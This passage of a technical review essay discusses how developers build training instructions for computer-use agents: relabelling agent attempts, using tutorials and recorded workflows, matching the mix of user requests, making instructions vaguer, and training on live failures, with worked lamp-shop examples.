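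This should help with documents and spreadsheets, which Comet's users often asked about but the explorers on public websites rarely covered. A presentation with inconsistent headings gives the model a problem that a person might want to fix. But the model still isn't given the file's purpose. From a sales spreadsheet, it may generate a request for a chart when the owner wanted to know which customers hadn't paid.

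The pipeline checks instructions for realism, but it also requires them to be unambiguous, which excludes many requests people type. It records which functions it has covered in each program and encourages the explorer to try others. This improves coverage but probably moves the mix of tasks away from everyday use. OS-Helix's gains on OSWorld-Verified show that the data is useful for training, but they don't show whether it is realistic.

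### Starting with what people already do

*AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that collects tutorials from the web, turns them into goals with step-by-step instructions, and uses these to guide an agent. Somebody thought each tutorial was worth writing, so its subject has at least some connection to demand. Tutorials could be especially useful for account settings, which Comet's users asked about on very many sites.

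Tutorials are a biased sample, though, because people write them about things that others find difficult, and few would explain how to put a lamp in a basket. A tutorial on returning an item also doesn't specify the item or the reason for the return, so a model has to invent them. Wang and colleagues add that tutorials can be out of date or impossible to follow on a new site.

ScribeAgent uses workflows recorded from people at work. Unlike an explorer, a person at work has a purpose, so there is a goal for a labeller to identify. But a model may still have to write the instruction afterwards and make the errors that Berkovitch and colleagues found. The tasks people do themselves may also differ from those they would give to an agent.

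SCUBA uses interviews as a source of tasks. Interviews let people explain their purposes and can reveal tasks that leave little trace in a recording, such as deciding not to send an invoice. But people are likely to mention the tasks they find important or annoying, so interviews are better for identifying kinds of tasks than for estimating how common each is.

### Relabelling attempts at given tasks

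Another approach is to give an agent an instruction and then relabel the attempt with whatever the agent achieved. The idea comes from robotics, where researchers call it hindsight experience replay. For example, when a robot misses its target, the attempt still shows how to reach the place where it ended up.

In the earlier formula for a retroactive training set, explore(τ) was the probability that the explorer produces trajectory τ. With given tasks, it becomes

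explore(τ) = Σᵣ p(r) × attempt(τ | r)

where p(r) is the share of instruction r in the starting set and attempt(τ | r) is the probability that an attempt at r produces τ. If the starting set consists of users' requests, the frequency of each request now affects what the labeller sees. An agent that has to return a lamp will usually head for the returns page, which a free explorer might never find.

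Suppose 100 customers ask to return a lamp. The agent completes 10 of the returns, gets only as far as the returns form in 50, and gets lost among the product pages in 40. Relabelling might produce 10 instructions to return a lamp, 50 to open the returns form and 40 to find a lamp. Most of these instructions are about returns, but only a tenth match what the customers wanted.

In *AgentHER*, the labeller also sees the original instruction and uses it as a guide to style. The new instruction has to read like a natural request and be about as complex as the original, which should keep length and tone close to those of the original instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo, chosen because it was weak, produced 3,000 failed attempts at WebArena tasks, and 2,144 received an accepted label. Annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of these labels valid, but this measures only whether the attempt fulfilled the new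 instruction.

In about 31% of the failures, the agent broke a condition in the instruction. If it was asked for a lamp under $40 and found one at $45, the instruction could be rewritten to ask for a lamp under $50. People do make such requests, but here the limit comes from what the agent happened to find.

The relabelled goals covered 14 of 18 clusters of task types, compared with 11 for the successful attempts. But there were more than four times as many relabelled goals, so they had more chances to fall into each cluster. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original instructions was 0.31. *AgentHER* treats this as a sign that the new goals complement the original instructions, but it also means that the new goals became less like them.

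*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the drift more clearly. In its method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, a model lists every goal that an agent reached, including side effects of successful attempts. In one test, a text-based simulation of household chores, an agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet instead put a mug on a fridge, and "put a mug on a fridge" became a new instruction.

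About as many of the original tasks required putting away two objects as one. After relabelling, one-object tasks were about twice as common as two-object tasks, because an agent that fails to put away the second object has usually put away the first. Tasks that required examining an object under a lamp were already rare in the original set and made up less than 5% of the relabelled one. The trained agent did worst on these tasks, completing about 55% of them.

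This happened even though the method gives more weight to longer and more direct demonstrations:

weight = (n ÷ T)^0.8 × n

where n is the number of actions relevant to the new goal and T is the total number of actions. A recording with 12 relevant actions out of 12 gets a weight of 12, while one with 4 out of 12 gets about 1.7. The weight favours harder tasks, but it doesn't depend on how much anyone wants the result.

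Li and colleagues acknowledge that goals an agent reaches by accident may have little value to users, and suggest scoring each one against the original instruction. If an agent tried to return a lamp and failed, the score could be used to keep "Start a return for the lamp" and reject "Find a lamp". Their labeller also had a list of permitted goal types. A developer working on ordinary websites would not have such a list, so labels there could resemble real requests even less.

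Neither study started with users' requests, so the labels may be close to benchmark tasks. A developer would need to start with real requests to get the method's main advantage.

### Matching the mix of requests

If a developer knows roughly how often people ask for each kind of task, the simplest remedy is to collect pairs in those proportions. Weighting existing pairs can't supply tasks that are missing, so the adjustment has to happen during collection. To end up with N pairs, the developer needs about

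attempts(k) = N × p(k) ÷ y(k)

attempts at task k, where p(k) is the users' share of that task and y(k) is the share of attempts that produce an accepted pair.

Collecting 1,000 pairs that match the lamp shop's mix of requests would require about 222 attempts at finding a product, 125 at newsletter settings and 750 at returns, given the pass rates in the earlier example. Order tracking would need another 800 attempts if a test account with past orders made it possible and half of those attempts passed.

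Nobody seems to have published a test of this with retroactive instructions. The method would correct the mix of subjects but not the difficulty, because the returns that pass are likely to be the simple ones. The best training mix may also differ from the users' mix. An agent might learn product searches from 50 examples and still need 1,000 for returns. Usage shares are therefore more reliable for choosing test tasks than for choosing training tasks.

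### Making instructions shorter and vaguer

A model can easily rewrite a detailed label to sound more like a customer's message, but depending on what it changes, the recording may no longer fit the new wording.

One option is to describe details indirectly, so that the agent has to look them up. *WRIT* (2026) describes an earlier system, CoVe, that does this with the values an agent needs. At the lamp shop, "the black Norra LED lamp" could become "the lamp I bought in March". There is still one right answer, but the explorer's recording doesn't include looking at past orders, so an agent would have to attempt the new instruction from the start.

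*Davinci-Tool* (2026) follows that order for agents that use software tools. A model writes a request based on exploration, and an agent then carries it out with guidance from that exploration. The 13,824 resulting demonstrations leave out the guidance, so the agent trained on them learns from actions aimed at the request.

Removing a detail is riskier. If "add the black Norra LED lamp to the basket" becomes "cheap desk lamp pls", the Norra is only one of several acceptable lamps, but training still treats the recorded click as the only right action and makes the others less likely. If the explorer usually picked the third result, the agent will learn to do the same, even if customers have no such preference. A new attempt at the rewritten request doesn't solve this if the check requires the same outcome, because it would reject a white lamp that the customer would have liked.

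Sometimes the agent should ask. Let q be the probability that its guess suits the customer, c the cost of a wrong guess and a the cost of a question. If a question would settle the matter, it is worth asking when

(1 − q) × c > a

Suppose one customer in four would object to a black lamp and returning it takes 20 minutes. Guessing then wastes five minutes on average, so a one-minute question is worth asking before a purchase. If the agent is only filling a basket and swapping the lamp takes ten seconds, it should guess.

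A retroactive label could be used to train an agent to ask for missing details, with the detail removed from the label becoming a simulated customer's answer. For example, given the instruction "Buy me the Norra lamp", the agent would ask which colour, and the customer would reply "black", making the recorded purchase right again. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a pipeline that models varied user behaviour and partly specified intentions when it generates trajectories, which could support this kind of exchange.

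It is still hard to know which details to remove. A customer may leave out an address because the shop already has it, but a model may delete the name of the product. Developers could study which details people omit on test platforms and copy those patterns, then check whether the rewritten instructions leave choices open as often as people's requests do. Simulated customers are also a weak substitute for people, because Mehri and colleagues' classifier easily told the two apart.

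### Training on live requests

Kovuru and Jannu propose using people's own instructions. On CoArena, their company's test platform, each task goes to two agents. If one fails, the system would save the instruction, the state of the computer before the first action, and a grader based on what went wrong. Before publishing the task for other agents to practise on, the system would replay the failed attempt to confirm that it still fails, and run a reference attempt to confirm that the grader accepts it.

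This removes the need to guess what a user might type. However, the authors say that none of the paper's figures were measured on a deployed system. In their example, a failure becomes a training task in 22 minutes, but the times for each stage are invented.

Using only failures also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose the lamp shop's customers submitted their requests to such a platform and both agents had the success rates from the earlier example. If their results were independent, the probability that exactly one would succeed is 2s(1 − s), where s is the success rate.

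| Task | Share of requests | Agents' success rate | Share of failed attempts | Share of cases where exactly one agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a product | 20% | 80% | 5% | 39% |
| Newsletter settings | 10% | 60% | 5% | 29% |
| Returns | 30% | 10% | 36% | 33% |
| Order tracking | 40% | 0% | 53% | 0% |

Failed attempts are useful for training because they concentrate on what the agents can't do. But if the reference attempt has to come from the other agent, order-tracking tasks drop out again, so a person or a stronger agent would have to complete them. A grader based on one successful result could also reject other good answers to a vague request.

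Consent and privacy limit what developers can collect. CoArena is designed to check that the user has agreed to publication before it accepts a task. It then removes personal data from the instruction, the screen images and the typed text, and stops if it can't remove all of it. The published procedure doesn't mention cleaning the saved starting state, though that state may contain files the user uploaded. A user also can't consent for other people whose names appear in an inbox.

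Removing personal data can also spoil the task. If the name is removed from "Ask Priya whether the lamp arrived", the agent can't tell which contact to ask. Replacing the name with the same invented one throughout would keep the task intact. Developers could also move requests onto a fictional person's computer, as Jang and colleagues did for their benchmark, though ideally they would keep the original wording.
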